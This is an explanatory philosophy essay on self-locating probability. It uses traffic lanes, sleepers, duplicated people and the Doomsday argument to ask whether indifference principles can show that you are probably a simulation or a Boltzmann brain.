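# Self-locating probability without a causal history: can it tell you whether you are a simulation or a Boltzmann brain?

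## Centred worlds and predictions about yourself

Self-locating probability deals with uncertainty about who, where or when you are, rather than about what the world is like. Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, gives the example of a sailor whose ship has a detailed digital map and a broken GPS. He knows what the sea around him looks like, but not where in it he is. Philosophers and physicists express this kind of uncertainty as probabilities and draw conclusions from them, some far-reaching. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, finds such probabilities used in theories of many universes, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, explanations of why time has a direction, and arguments that you may be a computer simulation.

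One modest use of self-locating probability is in traffic. A driver in a jam can reason, "I am probably in the slow lane", because cars bunch together where they move slowly, so at any moment more drivers are in the slow lane than in the fast one. Redelmeier and Tibshirani had argued in *Nature* that drivers who think the next lane is faster suffer from an illusion. Bostrom (2001) replied in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster* that the drivers are often right.

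The second use sounds similar. Suppose some civilisations run so many conscious minds as computer programs that the universe comes to hold far more simulated minds than biological ones. According to the argument, you should then conclude, "I am probably a simulation."

Both arguments start by counting observers and end with a conclusion about the person doing the counting. Few people object to the count. To decide whether it justifies the conclusion, we need a way to say exactly what each reasoner is uncertain about.

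### Credences and possible worlds

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga gives an example in which you are unsure whether the Yankees or the Dodgers won the 1955 World Series but lean towards the Yankees. If your credence in the Yankees is 0.6, your credence in the Dodgers should be 0.4, since one of the two won and credences in exclusive options that cover every case must add up to 1. A conditional credence is your credence in one thing on the supposition of another. For example, your credence that it will rain might be 0.2, but 0.9 supposing that the sky turns black.

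Credences are usually taken to be about possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, down to the last detail. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) pictured belief as finding your place among such worlds. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone, for example, is to take yourself to live in one of the worlds where it does. On this picture, learning a fact means ruling out every world where it is false. If your credence that the Yankees won is 0.6, you have spread 0.6 of your total credence over the worlds where they won.

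A possible world is complete, so it can contain more than one universe. Some cosmologists believe in a multiverse, a vast collection of universes that includes ours. Adlam counts the whole multiverse as a single possible world, on the grounds that its universes usually have causal links or common causes. Someone who is sure that the multiverse exists, and sure of everything in it, can still be unsure which universe she is in. She is then unsure where she is within one possible world, not which possible world is actual.

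### Lost in the library

Someone might know every fact about the world that an outside observer could list and still have something left to find out. The philosopher John Perry described a case of this kind in his 1977 paper *Frege on Demonstratives*. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, including the part he is sitting in. However much he reads, he will not know who or where he is until he is ready to think: this place is aisle five, floor six, of Main Library, Stanford, and I am Rudolf Lingens.

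Lingens needs something like the dot on a map that marks the map's own position. A map without the dot is no less accurate about the countryside, as Lewis pointed out, but it can't help a reader who doesn't know where he is.

An obvious objection, which Lewis accepted, is that Lingens could work out who and where he is. He can see a shelf, a lamp and an open biography, and his reading might convince him that exactly one person in the world is in that situation, namely Rudolf Lingens in aisle five. But he would then be relying on what he sees as well as on what the books contain, and the method works only if nobody else is in the same situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) concludes that, to keep Lingens lost, the storyteller must deprive him of every description that he could take to fit himself alone. This is why the literature contains so many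 paired amnesiacs and other unusual pairs.

Lewis gave an example. Suppose Lingens has learned from the books that there are two lost amnesiacs, one on floor six at Stanford and one low in the stacks of Widener Library at Harvard, and has worked out that he is one of them. The Stanford man gets out by going downstairs, and the Widener man by going up. In a world where both men go down, the choice is good for one and bad for the other. Lewis counted eight cases for Lingens to weigh, since he could be either man and each man could go up or down, but only four kinds of world. If Lingens could divide his confidence only among worlds, he could not represent what matters most to him when he picks a staircase.

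In a purer example from Lewis, two gods know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every fact available to an outside observer. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Their ignorance would remain even if there were a second world, alike in every quality, where the gods had swapped places. Lewis was willing to grant such a world and let the manna god know that he doesn't live there. The god's own world would still have two mountains, and for all he knew he could be on either.

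### Centred worlds

A possible world specifies how everything is, but not which individual you are or what time it is now. The standard repair is to use centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and a marked time. Elga writes a centred world as a triple ⟨*w*, *i*, *t*⟩, where *i* is someone who exists in world *w* and *t* is a time.

The idea of a centred world goes back to W. V. Quine, whose example Lewis retells. A cat chased by a dog wants to be on the roof and fears the dog's jaws. Suppose a world contains two cats just like it, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. We can't say whether this is the world the cat wants or the one it fears until we mark one of the two cats as the centre. It is the world the cat wants if we mark the one on the roof, and the world it fears if we mark the other.

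Lewis observed that we can replace the space of worlds in ordinary decision theory with the space of centred worlds and leave everything else alone. Credences still attach to regions of the space and still add up to 1. Lingens can now have a credence of 0.7 that he is the Stanford man and 0.3 that he is the Widener man, even if he is certain of every fact about both. A credence like this, about who, where or when you are, is called a self-locating credence. Since each centred world belongs to a possible world, your credence in a possible world is the sum of your credences in its centred worlds.

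So the framework has room for the numbers. It does not settle what the numbers should be.

### Duplicates and indifference

The hardest cases involve subjective duplicates, observers whose experiences and apparent memories are indistinguishable from the inside. They may still differ greatly in where they are, what their bodies are made of, or how long they have to live. One person at two different times can also count as duplicates. Elga describes a man called O'Leary who spends the night in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00. By the second waking he will have forgotten the first, so he cannot tell from his experience at either waking which hour it is.

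How should duplicates divide their credence? Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, starts from a simple case. There are two indistinguishable rooms, R1 and R2, each with one person inside, and the two people are duplicates of each other at every moment. Both know all this. How confident should either of them be that he is in R1? Builes takes the obvious answer to be 1/2, and generalises it into a principle that he names Center Indifference. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be any two centred worlds that belong to the same possible world and are both compatible with your evidence. Then rationality requires that

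$$\mathrm{Cr}(c_1 \mid c_1 \text{ or } c_2) = 1/2,$$

where Cr is your credence and the upright bar means "supposing that". In words: supposing that you are at one of these two centres, you should think each equally likely.

The conditional form lets the principle apply to people who are unsure about much else. The person in the room may also be unsure about the weather outside, and so consider many worlds possible, but Center Indifference concerns only how credence is split within each world. The left-hand side equals $\mathrm{Cr}(c_1)$ divided by $\mathrm{Cr}(c_1) + \mathrm{Cr}(c_2)$, which is 1/2 only when the two credences are equal. If a world contains *n* centres that fit your evidence, the same reasoning applies to every pair, so each centre must get 1/*n* of your credence in that world. Builes also states this finite version separately, as a fallback for anyone troubled by infinite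 cases. With infinitely many rooms, equal shares would mean a credence of 0 in each room, even though you are certain to be in one of them.

Builes's wording differs from an earlier principle of Elga's, which required equal credence between centred worlds in the same possible world whose occupants have indistinguishable experiences. Builes's condition is only that both centres are compatible with your evidence. Suppose your world also contains a brain in a vat with exactly your experiences. Under Elga's principle, you must take seriously the possibility that you are the brain. But some philosophers hold that if a person has hands, that fact is part of her evidence, even though the brain's experiences are the same as hers. If they are right and you have hands, being the brain is incompatible with your evidence, so Center Indifference does not require you to give that possibility any credence.

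Neither principle compares one possible world with another. Elga wrote that it would be absurd to claim that you should give equal credence to the actual world centred on you and a different possible world centred on a brain in a vat that feels just as you do. His principle doesn't imply this, he explained, because the two centres are in different worlds. You can still think it very unlikely that you live in the vat world. The principle applies only once you believe that you and the deceived brain exist in the same world.

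The Self-Sampling Assumption is a broader rule, under which you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, who need not be duplicates. For example, if the class is all the drivers now on a stretch of motorway, and most of them are in the slow lane, a driver should conclude that they are probably in the slow lane.

### Predictions in two steps

The argument that you are probably a simulation now has a clear form, and it shares that form with other disputed predictions.

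1. According to some theory, most of the observers with your experiences are of kind K.
2. By indifference, you are therefore probably of kind K.

For the simulation argument, K is "simulated", and the theory is a view about what advanced civilisations will do with their computers. In a version from physics, K is "Boltzmann brain". A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms by a chance fluctuation of matter, has false memories, and usually lasts only a moment. Such brains form extremely rarely. But Adlam notes that if standard statistical mechanics (the physics of very large numbers of particles) is right, there may be good reason to think that the world contains many more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people, and that many of them are having exactly the experiences you are having now. Step two then implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain.

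Suppose a theory says that 1,000 observers are in situations that fit your evidence, and that 990 of them are of kind K. Center Indifference gives each of the 1,000 an equal share of your credence, so your credence that you are of kind K, conditional on the theory being true, should be 0.99. If your credence in the theory is only 0.6, your overall credence that you are of kind K should be at least 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594. It may be higher, since some rival theory might also place observers of kind K among your duplicates. Doubt about the theory lowers the overall figure but doesn't change the conditional credence of 0.99.

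The first step, that most minds like yours are simulations, is a claim about the world. People can argue about it without mentioning themselves, for example by asking what computers can do or whether a program could be conscious, and many reject the simulation argument at this step. Like Lingens with his books, someone who fully accepts the first step knows how many minds of each kind there are, but still needs a reason to move from "most of them are" to the claim about themselves, "I probably am".

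Elga and Builes think that rationality requires the move. Adlam replies in a short companion essay, *Questioning Self-Location*, that the simulation argument works only if you are rationally required to give equal credence to being each consciousness compatible with your experiences. Without that requirement, you could accept that simulated minds vastly outnumber unsimulated ones and still put most of your credence on being unsimulated.

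## Traffic lanes and clocks: when a causal process settles where you are

The driver in the traffic jam also reasons from "most of them are" to "I probably am", but in her case we can say where the probability comes from and how she could find out it was wrong.

### Why the next lane looks faster

Redelmeier and Tibshirani suspected that drivers make many lane changes, which cause collisions, for no good reason. They simulated two congested lanes with the same average speed, did not let the cars change lanes, and followed one car for ten minutes at a time. On average, other cars overtook it during 43 of the 600 seconds, and it passed other cars during only 33, even though it passed as many cars as overtook it, about 46 each way. This happens because cars bunch up when they slow down and spread out when they speed up, so a driver can pass three crawling cars in one second, while fast cars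 overtake her one by one. If she compares the time she spends passing with the time she spends being overtaken, she will feel that her lane is slower, even though both lanes have the same average speed.

They also filmed the next lane from a moving car in rush hour and showed 120 driving students four minutes of the footage in which that lane was slightly slower overall. Of these students, 70% said the next lane was faster, and 65% would have moved into it if it was safe.

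The two researchers also offered psychological explanations, which Bostrom quotes. Drivers may look at the next lane more often when they are moving slowly and have little to do. Cars that pass them stay in view longer than cars they pass. Being overtaken may also bother drivers more than overtaking pleases them. The researchers advised drivers to resist small temptations to change lanes.

Bostrom allowed that all of this might happen, but thought there was a simpler explanation, which he illustrated with fishing. If you catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, you can't conclude that the pond has no small ones, because they may slip through your net. A survey of drivers can be skewed in a similar way. Slow lanes hold more cars per kilometre, so most randomly chosen drivers will be in the slower lane, and will be right to say that the next one is faster. On this view, a driver considering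 only her own case should treat her present observation as a random sample from all drivers' observations, and so conclude that the next lane is probably faster.

This explains a good deal, but not why most of the students were wrong. They all watched the same clip of a lane that was in fact slower, and nobody had drawn them from a crowded lane. The count of cars also doesn't show that changing lanes is worthwhile. Bostrom argued that it is on average, leaving aside effort and risk, because the other lane usually moves faster over the next couple of miles. But the article gives no measurements of this, and in the computer model the lane that seemed faster for more of the time was no faster over the ten minutes.

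### Two ways to pick a driver

To get a number, take a road with two lanes that each pass 1,200 cars an hour, one lane at 30 km/h and the other at 60 km/h, and suppose that nobody changes lanes. The figure of 1,200 is a flow, which you measure by standing at one point and counting for a while. The traffic argument needs a density, the number of cars on a stretch of road at one moment. During an hour, 1,200 slow cars pass a roadside post, and by the end of it the first of them is 30 km down the road. So 1,200 cars occupy 30 km, which makes 40 cars per km. The 1,200 fast cars occupy 60 km, which makes 20 per km. In general,

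$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{flow}}{\text{speed}}.$$

If we pick a random driver on the road at a random moment, the probability that they are in the slow lane is 2/3, because each 10 km of road has 400 drivers in the slow lane and 200 in the fast lane. If we instead pick a random driver from the 2,400 who enter during an hour, the probability is 1/2, because half of them enter the slow lane.

Both figures are correct for the same cars. A slow driver takes 20 minutes to cover the 10 km and a fast driver takes 10, so at a random moment you are twice as likely to find a given slow driver on the road as a given fast one.

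An observer could check either figure with a camera. *Microscopic and macroscopic traffic flow variables*, a chapter of TU Delft lecture notes, describes measuring density by filming or photographing the road from a plane or a high vantage point and counting the cars on a section. Photographs of this road taken at random moments would show, on average, two cars in the slow lane for every one in the fast lane. A camera at the entrance would record equal numbers entering each lane.

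Engineers have to distinguish the two counts because their data often come from the roadside. In an example from NPTEL's *Traffic Stream Characteristics*, part of an Indian engineering course, equal numbers of cars pass a point at 10 and at 20 metres per second, so the average speed measured there is 15. But at any moment the road holds twice as many slow cars as fast ones, so the average speed of the cars on it is only about 13.3.

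A detector in the road over-represents fast cars, because in any ten seconds a fast car can reach it from further away than a slow one. Weighting each car by 1 divided by its speed corrects this. On the imaginary road, the weighting turns the equal roadside counts into 1/30 against 1/60, or two to one, which matches the aerial photographs. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Zuylen (2009), in *Empirical differences between time mean speed and space mean speed*, used four weeks of data from detectors under the Amsterdam ring road, which had logged the time and speed of every passing car. They found that the weighted and unweighted average speeds could differ by up to a factor of four, and that the gap was widest at low speeds, so how you pick a driver matters a great deal in a jam.

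The answer given by the Self-Sampling Assumption depends on the class of observers. If the class is the drivers on the road now, your probability of being in the slow lane is 2/3. If it is everyone who uses the road today, the probability is 1/2. In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom makes the traffic argument more precise by replacing observers with observer-moments, which are short time-segments of an observer. A slow trip contains twice as many moments as a fast one, so the probability is again 2/3.

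According to the same chapter, the crowding of slow lanes suggests, but "doesn't logically imply", that the average driver spends more of her time in them. Suppose the slow lane carries only 400 lorries an hour at 30 km/h, while the fast lane still carries 1,200 cars at 60 km/h. The slow lane now holds about 13 vehicles per km and the fast lane 20, so a driver at a random moment is in the fast lane with probability 0.6. A driver who inferred from the slow lane's speed alone that she was probably in it would be wrong, and she could see this from an aerial photograph.

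### When the driver asks the question

When a driver is alone in her car, nobody picks her at random. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* calls the selection effect in this case observational, because it comes from her being the person who wonders. If so, the right figure depends on when she wonders. It is 2/3 if she is equally likely to wonder at any moment on the road, and 1/2 if she wonders exactly once per trip, as she enters.

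The psychological findings suggest that neither is quite right. Suppose drivers glance across at the next lane twice as often, per minute, when they are in the slow lane. A driver who catches herself glancing across should then raise her odds of being in the slow lane from 2:1 to 4:1, a credence of 4/5. Redelmeier and Tibshirani offered this habit as a source of illusion. On these assumptions it has the opposite effect, since drivers would suspect they were in the slow lane mostly when they were.

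Bradley's *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* illustrates the general point with an urn. Someone takes out one ball, and it is small. You have learned that the urn contained a small ball, but this may not be your total evidence, since you may also know whether the ball was drawn randomly or by a biased procedure. If someone had searched the urn for a small ball, finding one would tell you little about the other balls.

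### Waking without a clock

Uncertainty about the time works the same way, although only one person is involved. In an example from Adlam, a woman wakes without an alarm and has not yet looked at a clock. She doesn't know what time it is, so her credences about the time are self-locating. But she wakes at only one time on any given morning, and biological processes in her body determine when. If she went to bed at midnight and it is now seven, she slept for seven hours; if it is six, she slept for six. Her credence that it is seven is therefore a credence about how long a particular person slept, and other people can have it too. A friend in another city, who knows exactly what time it is, can ask how long this woman sleeps without an alarm and weigh the same evidence.

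Suppose a camera in her bedroom has recorded a hundred nights without an alarm, all starting at midnight. She woke at six on 50 of them and at eight on the other 50. When she next wakes, she should be equally confident that it is six and that it is eight.

As with the driver, the figure depends on how we pick the moment. Suppose she lies awake in the dark for 40 minutes on early mornings and 20 minutes on late ones. Her friend calls at a random time and finds her awake in the dark, with no idea how long she has been lying there. She spends twice as much time in that state on early mornings, so her credence that she woke at six should now be 2/3. Over enough such calls, the recordings would show that she woke at six about two thirds of the time.

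When she does look at a clock, she learns about the world as well as about her place in it. Adlam points out that seeing seven o'clock can rightly change her beliefs about her health and sleeping habits, which are beliefs about a particular human being. The inference doesn't depend on that person being her.

### Credences that come from a process

Adlam calls uncertainty like the sleeper's *superficially self-locating*. You have it when you don't know which centred world you are in and each candidate belongs to a different possible world. The sleeper may be in a world where she woke at six or one where she woke at eight, but no candidate world contains both wakings on the same morning. O'Leary, in the trunk of his car, wakes at one and again at two in a single world, and Adlam calls that kind of uncertainty *pure*.

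It is less obvious that the driver's uncertainty is superficial, since both lanes exist in the actual world and the argument counts the drivers in them. Adlam still classes it as superficial, because a causal history put this driver in one position and not another. We can test this by handing her an aerial photograph of the road. If the number plates are legible, she will find her car at once. If they are blurred, she won't know which car is hers, but then she lacks an ordinary fact about the world, the location of the car with that number plate. That car is in the slow lane in one possible world and in the fast lane in another.

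Adlam uses this to explain how such a credence can be rationally required. We can ask the driver's question in the third person, about the car with that number plate, so her credence can take its value from the ordinary probability that belongs to the process distributing cars among lanes. The same applies to a process that wakes people up. These credences are then as objective as our credences about how long patients sleep after an anaesthetic, even though they are stated using the word "I".

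Such credences can also be tested. Adlam argues that this is because we can identify the person without first saying where she is, which leaves something to discover about her. Suppose the driver's phone buzzes at random moments during a year of commuting, and each time she notes whether she is in the slower lane. If she is there for two buzzes in three, a credence of 2/3 was a good one. If she is there for one in ten, she has been wrongly treating herself as an average driver.

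### A passenger in a windowless van

Adlam claims only that there is "often" a rationally compelling way to set these credences, and that we should match them to the process "as far as possible". We can see why these qualifications are needed if we remove the reasoner's knowledge of the process.

A passenger is riding in the back of a windowless van. She falls asleep before the van reaches the two-lane road and wakes somewhere on the 10 km stretch. She knows the flow and speed of traffic in each lane, but nothing about how the van came to be in its lane. What should her credence be that the van is in the slow lane?

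One answer is 1/2, on the grounds that there are two lanes and she knows of no reason for the van's driver to prefer either. This sounds like the neutral choice, but it isn't. If she is equally likely to wake in any minute of the journey, she has twice as many minutes in which to wake during a slow trip. For her credence on waking to come out at 1/2, she would have to think that the van enters the fast lane two times out of three:

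$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 20}{\tfrac13 \times 20 + \tfrac23 \times 10} = \frac12.$$

So a credence of 1/2 on waking commits her to a view about the van driver's habits, unless she thinks something other than chance woke her.

If she treats herself as a random person on the road, she gets 2/3. But this also assumes something about the process, namely that the van's driver chooses lanes in the same proportions as everyone else and that her waking had nothing to do with the lane. He may instead be late for a delivery and keep to the fast lane, or the constant braking in the slow lane may have woken her. Adlam says that when we don't know how an outcome comes about, choosing which possibilities to treat as equal is an attempt to guess features of the process. The passenger's 2/3 fits this description. Such a guess can be a sensible start, though experiment may later overturn it.

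A credence of 2/3 doesn't seem rationally required of her before she has any such evidence. A causal process put the van in its lane, just as one put the commuter in hers, but to have a compelling credence the passenger needs to know something about that process beyond the fact that it exists. Another passenger, who thinks that van drivers are mostly in a hurry, could reasonably start with a lower credence.

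Even with plenty of data, she would have to decide which data to use. Perhaps vans in general spend 40% of their time on this road in the slow lane, this driver spends 10%, and this driver in heavy rain spends 70%. If she knew enough about him and the traffic, she might be able to predict the lane with certainty. This is a difficulty for the idea that the process supplies *the* probability. But a police officer in a helicopter above the clouds, guessing the lane of the van with that number plate, faces the same difficulty, so it is no reason to doubt self-locating credences in particular.

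The passenger and the officer can also settle their disagreements in the same way. Suppose she makes the journey on ten days, and at a random moment on each she asks the driver which lane they are in. He says the fast one every time. If her guess was right and the trips are independent, the chance of this was $(1/3)^{10}$, or about one in 59,000, so she should give up the guess and lower her credence for the eleventh trip. The other passenger started from a lower figure and so has less to change, and after a few more trips the two will hardly differ. Their check relies on following the same van, with the same driver and number plate, from one day to the next.

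## Exact duplicates: when nothing settles which one you are

The passenger in the van could test her guess because she could follow the same van from one day to the next. Suppose instead that a laboratory puts a woman to sleep, makes two copies of her and destroys the original. A technician dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Each copy wakes with all the original's memories and wonders what colour her hair is. In this example of Adlam's, the copies have *pure* self-locating uncertainty because the centred worlds they are choosing between all belong to one possible world. That world contains both copies, and each is asking which of the two she is.

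### What makes a case pure

The copies must be subjective duplicates. If one had a headache and the other did not, we could ask whether the woman with the headache has blue hair, which is an ordinary question about the world.

Every fact that an outsider could state must also be settled. Suppose the copies lie in different beds and nobody knows the hair colour of the woman in the left-hand bed. Then there is one possible world where her hair is blue and another where it is green, and the copies have some ordinary uncertainty as well as the pure kind. Adlam therefore suggests specifying in advance that the woman on the left has blue hair and the woman on the right has green. A nurse watching them sleep then has credences of only 1 or 0 about the two women, because she can identify a woman only by bed or hair colour, and she can infer either one from the other.

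Finally, no process places "you" in one of the beds. Adlam distinguishes a process that produces a set of observers from one that puts a particular observer in one position rather than another, as traffic does to a driver. The machines and technicians in the laboratory only produced the two women. There are physical facts about how the woman on the left and the woman on the right each came to exist, but no further physical fact about which one is you.

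### When one dye stings

Now suppose that exactly one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, and neither copy knows which. The copy who wakes with sore eyes still doesn't know her hair colour, but Adlam counts her uncertainty as superficial, because "the woman with sore eyes" describes one person and leaves her hair colour open. She has blue hair in a possible world where the blue dye stings and green hair in one where the green dye stings.

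She is now asking the same question as a chemist who has never met her and wants to know which dye irritates the eyes. If the blue dye contains a known irritant and the green one doesn't, she should be fairly sure that her hair is blue. If she knows nothing about the dyes, she can start from a guess, which someone else can correct by testing the dyes.

We can tell the two cases apart by imagining that each copy gets a complete description of the world. The woman with sore eyes reads that the blue dye stings, so she knows her hair is blue. Without the sting, a copy reads that the woman on the left has blue hair and the woman on the right has green, but she already knew that, and it doesn't tell her which woman she is.

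On Adlam's view, the woman's sore eyes make a large difference even though the pain is no evidence for either colour. If she thinks each dye was equally likely to be the one that stings, her credence in blue is 1/2, which is also what Center Indifference would have given her without the sting. But without the sting, the 1/2 was optional because it concerned only which duplicate she was, whereas now it is a claim about the chemistry of the dyes.

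Pure cases are therefore easily disrupted. Soon after waking, one copy may hear a lorry and the other a blackbird. "The woman who heard the blackbird" then describes only one of them, and whether she is on the left depends on where the blackbird was. The copies may know nothing about local blackbirds, so their credences may be no better than before, but they now have something to investigate. An exact match between two copies might last only seconds, but in a world with an enormous number of observers, some will go on matching whatever happens. People who argue that you are probably a simulation or a Boltzmann brain usually have worlds of that size in mind.

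### A brain with a past

Adlam thinks philosophers often slide from one kind of uncertainty to the other, and gives Bostrom as an example. In *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, Bostrom imagines an otherwise empty world where an automaton tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates ten people, and on tails only one, whom Bostrom calls the group in either case. One more person, the bookie, exists either way. Everybody knows the set-up and whether they are the bookie.

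Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the bookie's chance of being the bookie was 1/11 if the coin landed heads, since there would be eleven people, and 1/2 if it landed tails. So her credence in heads should be

$$\frac{1/11}{1/11 + 1/2} = \frac{2}{13}.$$

By the same method, a member of the group should have a credence of 20/31 in heads. So the bookie and the group disagree about a fair coin, although their information differs only on facts of the form "I am the bookie".

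Bostrom considered the worry that this gives observers some mysterious quality beyond the physical facts, and replied by retelling the story in terms of brains. A brain called Alpha remembers having been in certain states. Alpha can ask how likely it is that the brain with that past is the bookie, first supposing that two brains exist and then supposing that eleven do. This question involves only physical things, and the probabilities are the same as in the original story.

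Adlam objects that this changes the subject. If only one brain has Alpha's past, that past singles Alpha out, just as sore eyes single out one of the women. The brain with that past is the bookie in one possible world and not in another, so Alpha's uncertainty is superficial. Bostrom has explained superficial credences in physical terms, but the worry about pure ones remains.

Adlam says that Bostrom's case at first seems to involve copies of a brain, which isn't quite fair to the text. Bostrom never calls the brains copies, and he gives another brain, Beta, a different past from Alpha's, so his example was superficial from the start. But he offered it to reassure people about the Self-Sampling Assumption in general, and it can't reassure anyone about exact duplicates. If all eleven brains remembered the same past, Alpha couldn't use that past to say which of them he was asking about.

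Even Alpha's own figures depend on how he came by his memories. They are right if a brain with his past was certain to exist whichever way the coin landed, and the automaton then chose the bookie at random from all the brains. But if the automaton always gives that past to the bookie, Alpha learns nothing about the coin from finding out that he is the bookie, and his credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Bostrom acknowledges that his example contains no physical mechanism like drawing a ball from an urn. He says that the randomness comes from each observer treating himself as a random sample, and that this merely restates his starting assumption.

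### Several worlds at once

Adlam treats the pure case as an idealisation, because nobody knows exactly which possible world she lives in. The copies in the laboratory, for example, don't know whether it is raining outside. Each copy therefore has four centred worlds to consider, since she could be on the left or the right, and it could be rainy or dry. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain, she gives 0.3 of her credence to the rainy worlds and 0.7 to the dry ones. This can be rationally required, because the forecast is evidence about the weather. She then splits each share between left and right, and according to Adlam nothing determines how she should do so.

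This freedom can cause trouble. Suppose that she gives nine tenths of her rain credence to being the blue-haired copy, but only one tenth of her dry credence. A nurse tells her that her hair is blue, and she updates in the usual way by discarding the green-haired possibilities. Her credence in rain is now

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79.$$

She seems to have learned about the weather from the colour of her hair, though there would be a blue-haired copy whether or not it rained.

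Someone who follows Center Indifference avoids this because she splits both shares in half, so the news about her hair leaves rain at 0.3. Adlam's solution is to set credences in worlds first and not let purely self-locating news change them. The copy would then keep 0.3 for rain and move all of it to the blue-haired centre. This protects her beliefs about the weather, but she has to give up the usual updating rule whenever the news is about which duplicate she is.

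### Amnesiacs with histories

Each copy has a causal history. The machine built one woman in the left-hand bed, the technician picked up the blue bottle, and so on. These events fully explain why the woman on the left has blue hair, but they don't settle which woman you are.

The difference can't lie entirely in how the copies came into existence. A driver existed before she joined the traffic, so we can follow her into her lane, while the copy on the left has never been anywhere else. But pure uncertainty doesn't require copying. Bostrom describes two amnesiacs in a library, one on the first floor and one on the second, who know exactly which possible world is actual but not which floor they are on.

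Suppose the two men in the library are called Smith and Jones, and their experiences match. Both know that Smith stayed on the first floor because his knee hurt, and that Jones went upstairs to look for an atlas. So each man knows all about the process that put them where they are, but is still unsure which floor he is on.

Neither man has a way to refer to himself that leaves open which floor he is on. The name "Smith" doesn't help, because each man knows where Smith is but not whether he is Smith. The driver knows her own name and number plate, so she can ask which lane that car is in. If she forgot both, and an equally forgetful driver in the other lane had the same experiences, an aerial photograph with legible number plates would no longer tell her which lane she was in. We can explain how Smith came to be on the first floor, but no process made somebody Smith when he might have been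 Jones.

### Why not treat it like a die?

Some people think all this is unnecessary because the existence of another copy makes no difference. On their view, a copy's hair is either blue or green and she has no evidence either way, so the probability of blue is 1/2, just as it is for a coin that has landed out of sight.

They are right about superficial cases, which need no special category because we can rewrite the credences as ordinary ones, like those about which dye stings. If the laboratory had made only one copy and tossed a coin to choose the dye, the uncertainty about her hair would also be ordinary.

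The 1/2 is hard to interpret for two copies. We can explain the probability of a six by imagining many throws of a die and counting the sixes. But if the laboratory repeats its experiment a thousand times, every run produces one woman with blue hair and one with green. We can't count the runs in which "I" had blue hair unless we first decide which woman to look at in each run. If we picked one at random from each run, about half of those we picked would have blue hair. The laboratory did no such picking, though, and reasoning as if it had assumes that the copies deserve equal credence.

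If the laboratory makes three copies and dyes two copies' hair blue and the third's green, the rule for the hidden coin no longer gives a clear answer. A copy who considers only that her hair is either blue or green, with no evidence for either, will give blue a probability of 1/2, while one who counts the women will give it 2/3. Most people prefer 2/3, and there may be a good argument for it, but it must show why we should count women rather than colours. With a die or a coin, we could settle such a dispute by rolling or tossing it repeatedly.

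### "Which one will I be?"

Before she leaves home, the driver can estimate which lane she will be in. The woman in the laboratory, however, has no uncertainty about where she is in the world on the evening before the copying. She knows that she is the original, about to fall asleep, and that a woman with blue hair and a woman with green hair will wake up.

She might still ask, "Which one will I be?" *Questioning Self-Location* describes a case in which the original is destroyed, so that no duplicate is continuous with her in space and time. If she thinks this amounts to dying, she can expect to be neither copy. If she thinks survival consists in somebody waking with her memories, both copies have the same claim to be her, and she can expect to wake with blue hair and also to wake with green. Neither view leaves her with a probability to estimate. She could get one by supposing that she has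 something like a soul, which will go to exactly one of the copies. Her uncertainty would then be superficial, because the soul would go to the left-hand bed in one possible world and to the right-hand bed in another. Someone who believes in souls of this kind can therefore reject Adlam's description of the case.

According to Adlam, pure self-locating credences make sense only from the point of view of someone who is already one of the observers and can point to herself. So the copies acquire a new uncertainty when they wake up, even though they have forgotten nothing and the experiment has gone as they expected.

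Even if the original survived, the duplicates could not tell which one they were. Suppose the laboratory makes one copy and leaves the original asleep in her own body. Beforehand, she has good reason to say that she will be the one in the old body. But both women will remember saying so, and on waking each will wonder whether she is the original, as Dr Evil does in Elga's thought experiment.

A later update to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once. That would be a simple answer to the question asked before the copying, but it is less convincing afterwards. Until a copy finds a mirror, she doesn't know which colour she will see. Even if she thinks of herself as both women, she still needs some way to express what she is about to find out.

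### Your place in the birth order

A harder test for Adlam's distinction involves no copying or amnesia. Number all the humans who will ever live in order of birth, and suppose that your number is about 100 billion. Consider two hypotheses, which you think equally likely before taking your number into account: that there will be 200 billion humans in total, or that there will be 200 trillion. If you apply the Self-Sampling Assumption to all humans, your chance of having your particular number *r* is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger, so

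$$\frac{P(\text{small} \mid r)}{P(\text{large} \mid r)} = \frac{1/(2 \times 10^{11})}{1/(2 \times 10^{14})} = 1{,}000.$$

You should be about 99.9% confident that the total is the smaller one, in which case only about as many people will come after you as came before.

This is the Doomsday argument. In *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom credits Brandon Carter with thinking of it first and John Leslie with first setting it out clearly in print. Bostrom's example uses the same two totals but gives the smaller one a starting probability of only 5%, which rises to about 98%. He puts our place in the order of births at around 60 billion, but any number up to 200 billion gives the same result. He thinks the argument ultimately fails, though not for the reasons most people give.

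The calculation is the one we would use for numbered balls in an urn. Suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. If you draw a ball at random from one of them and it is number 7, you should be almost certain that it came from the urn with ten. George Sowers objected that someone physically draws the ball in the urn case, but nothing like that happens in the Doomsday argument. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom agreed that no physical mechanism scatters observers through time. He replied that the claim is only that you should assign your credences as if you were a random sample.

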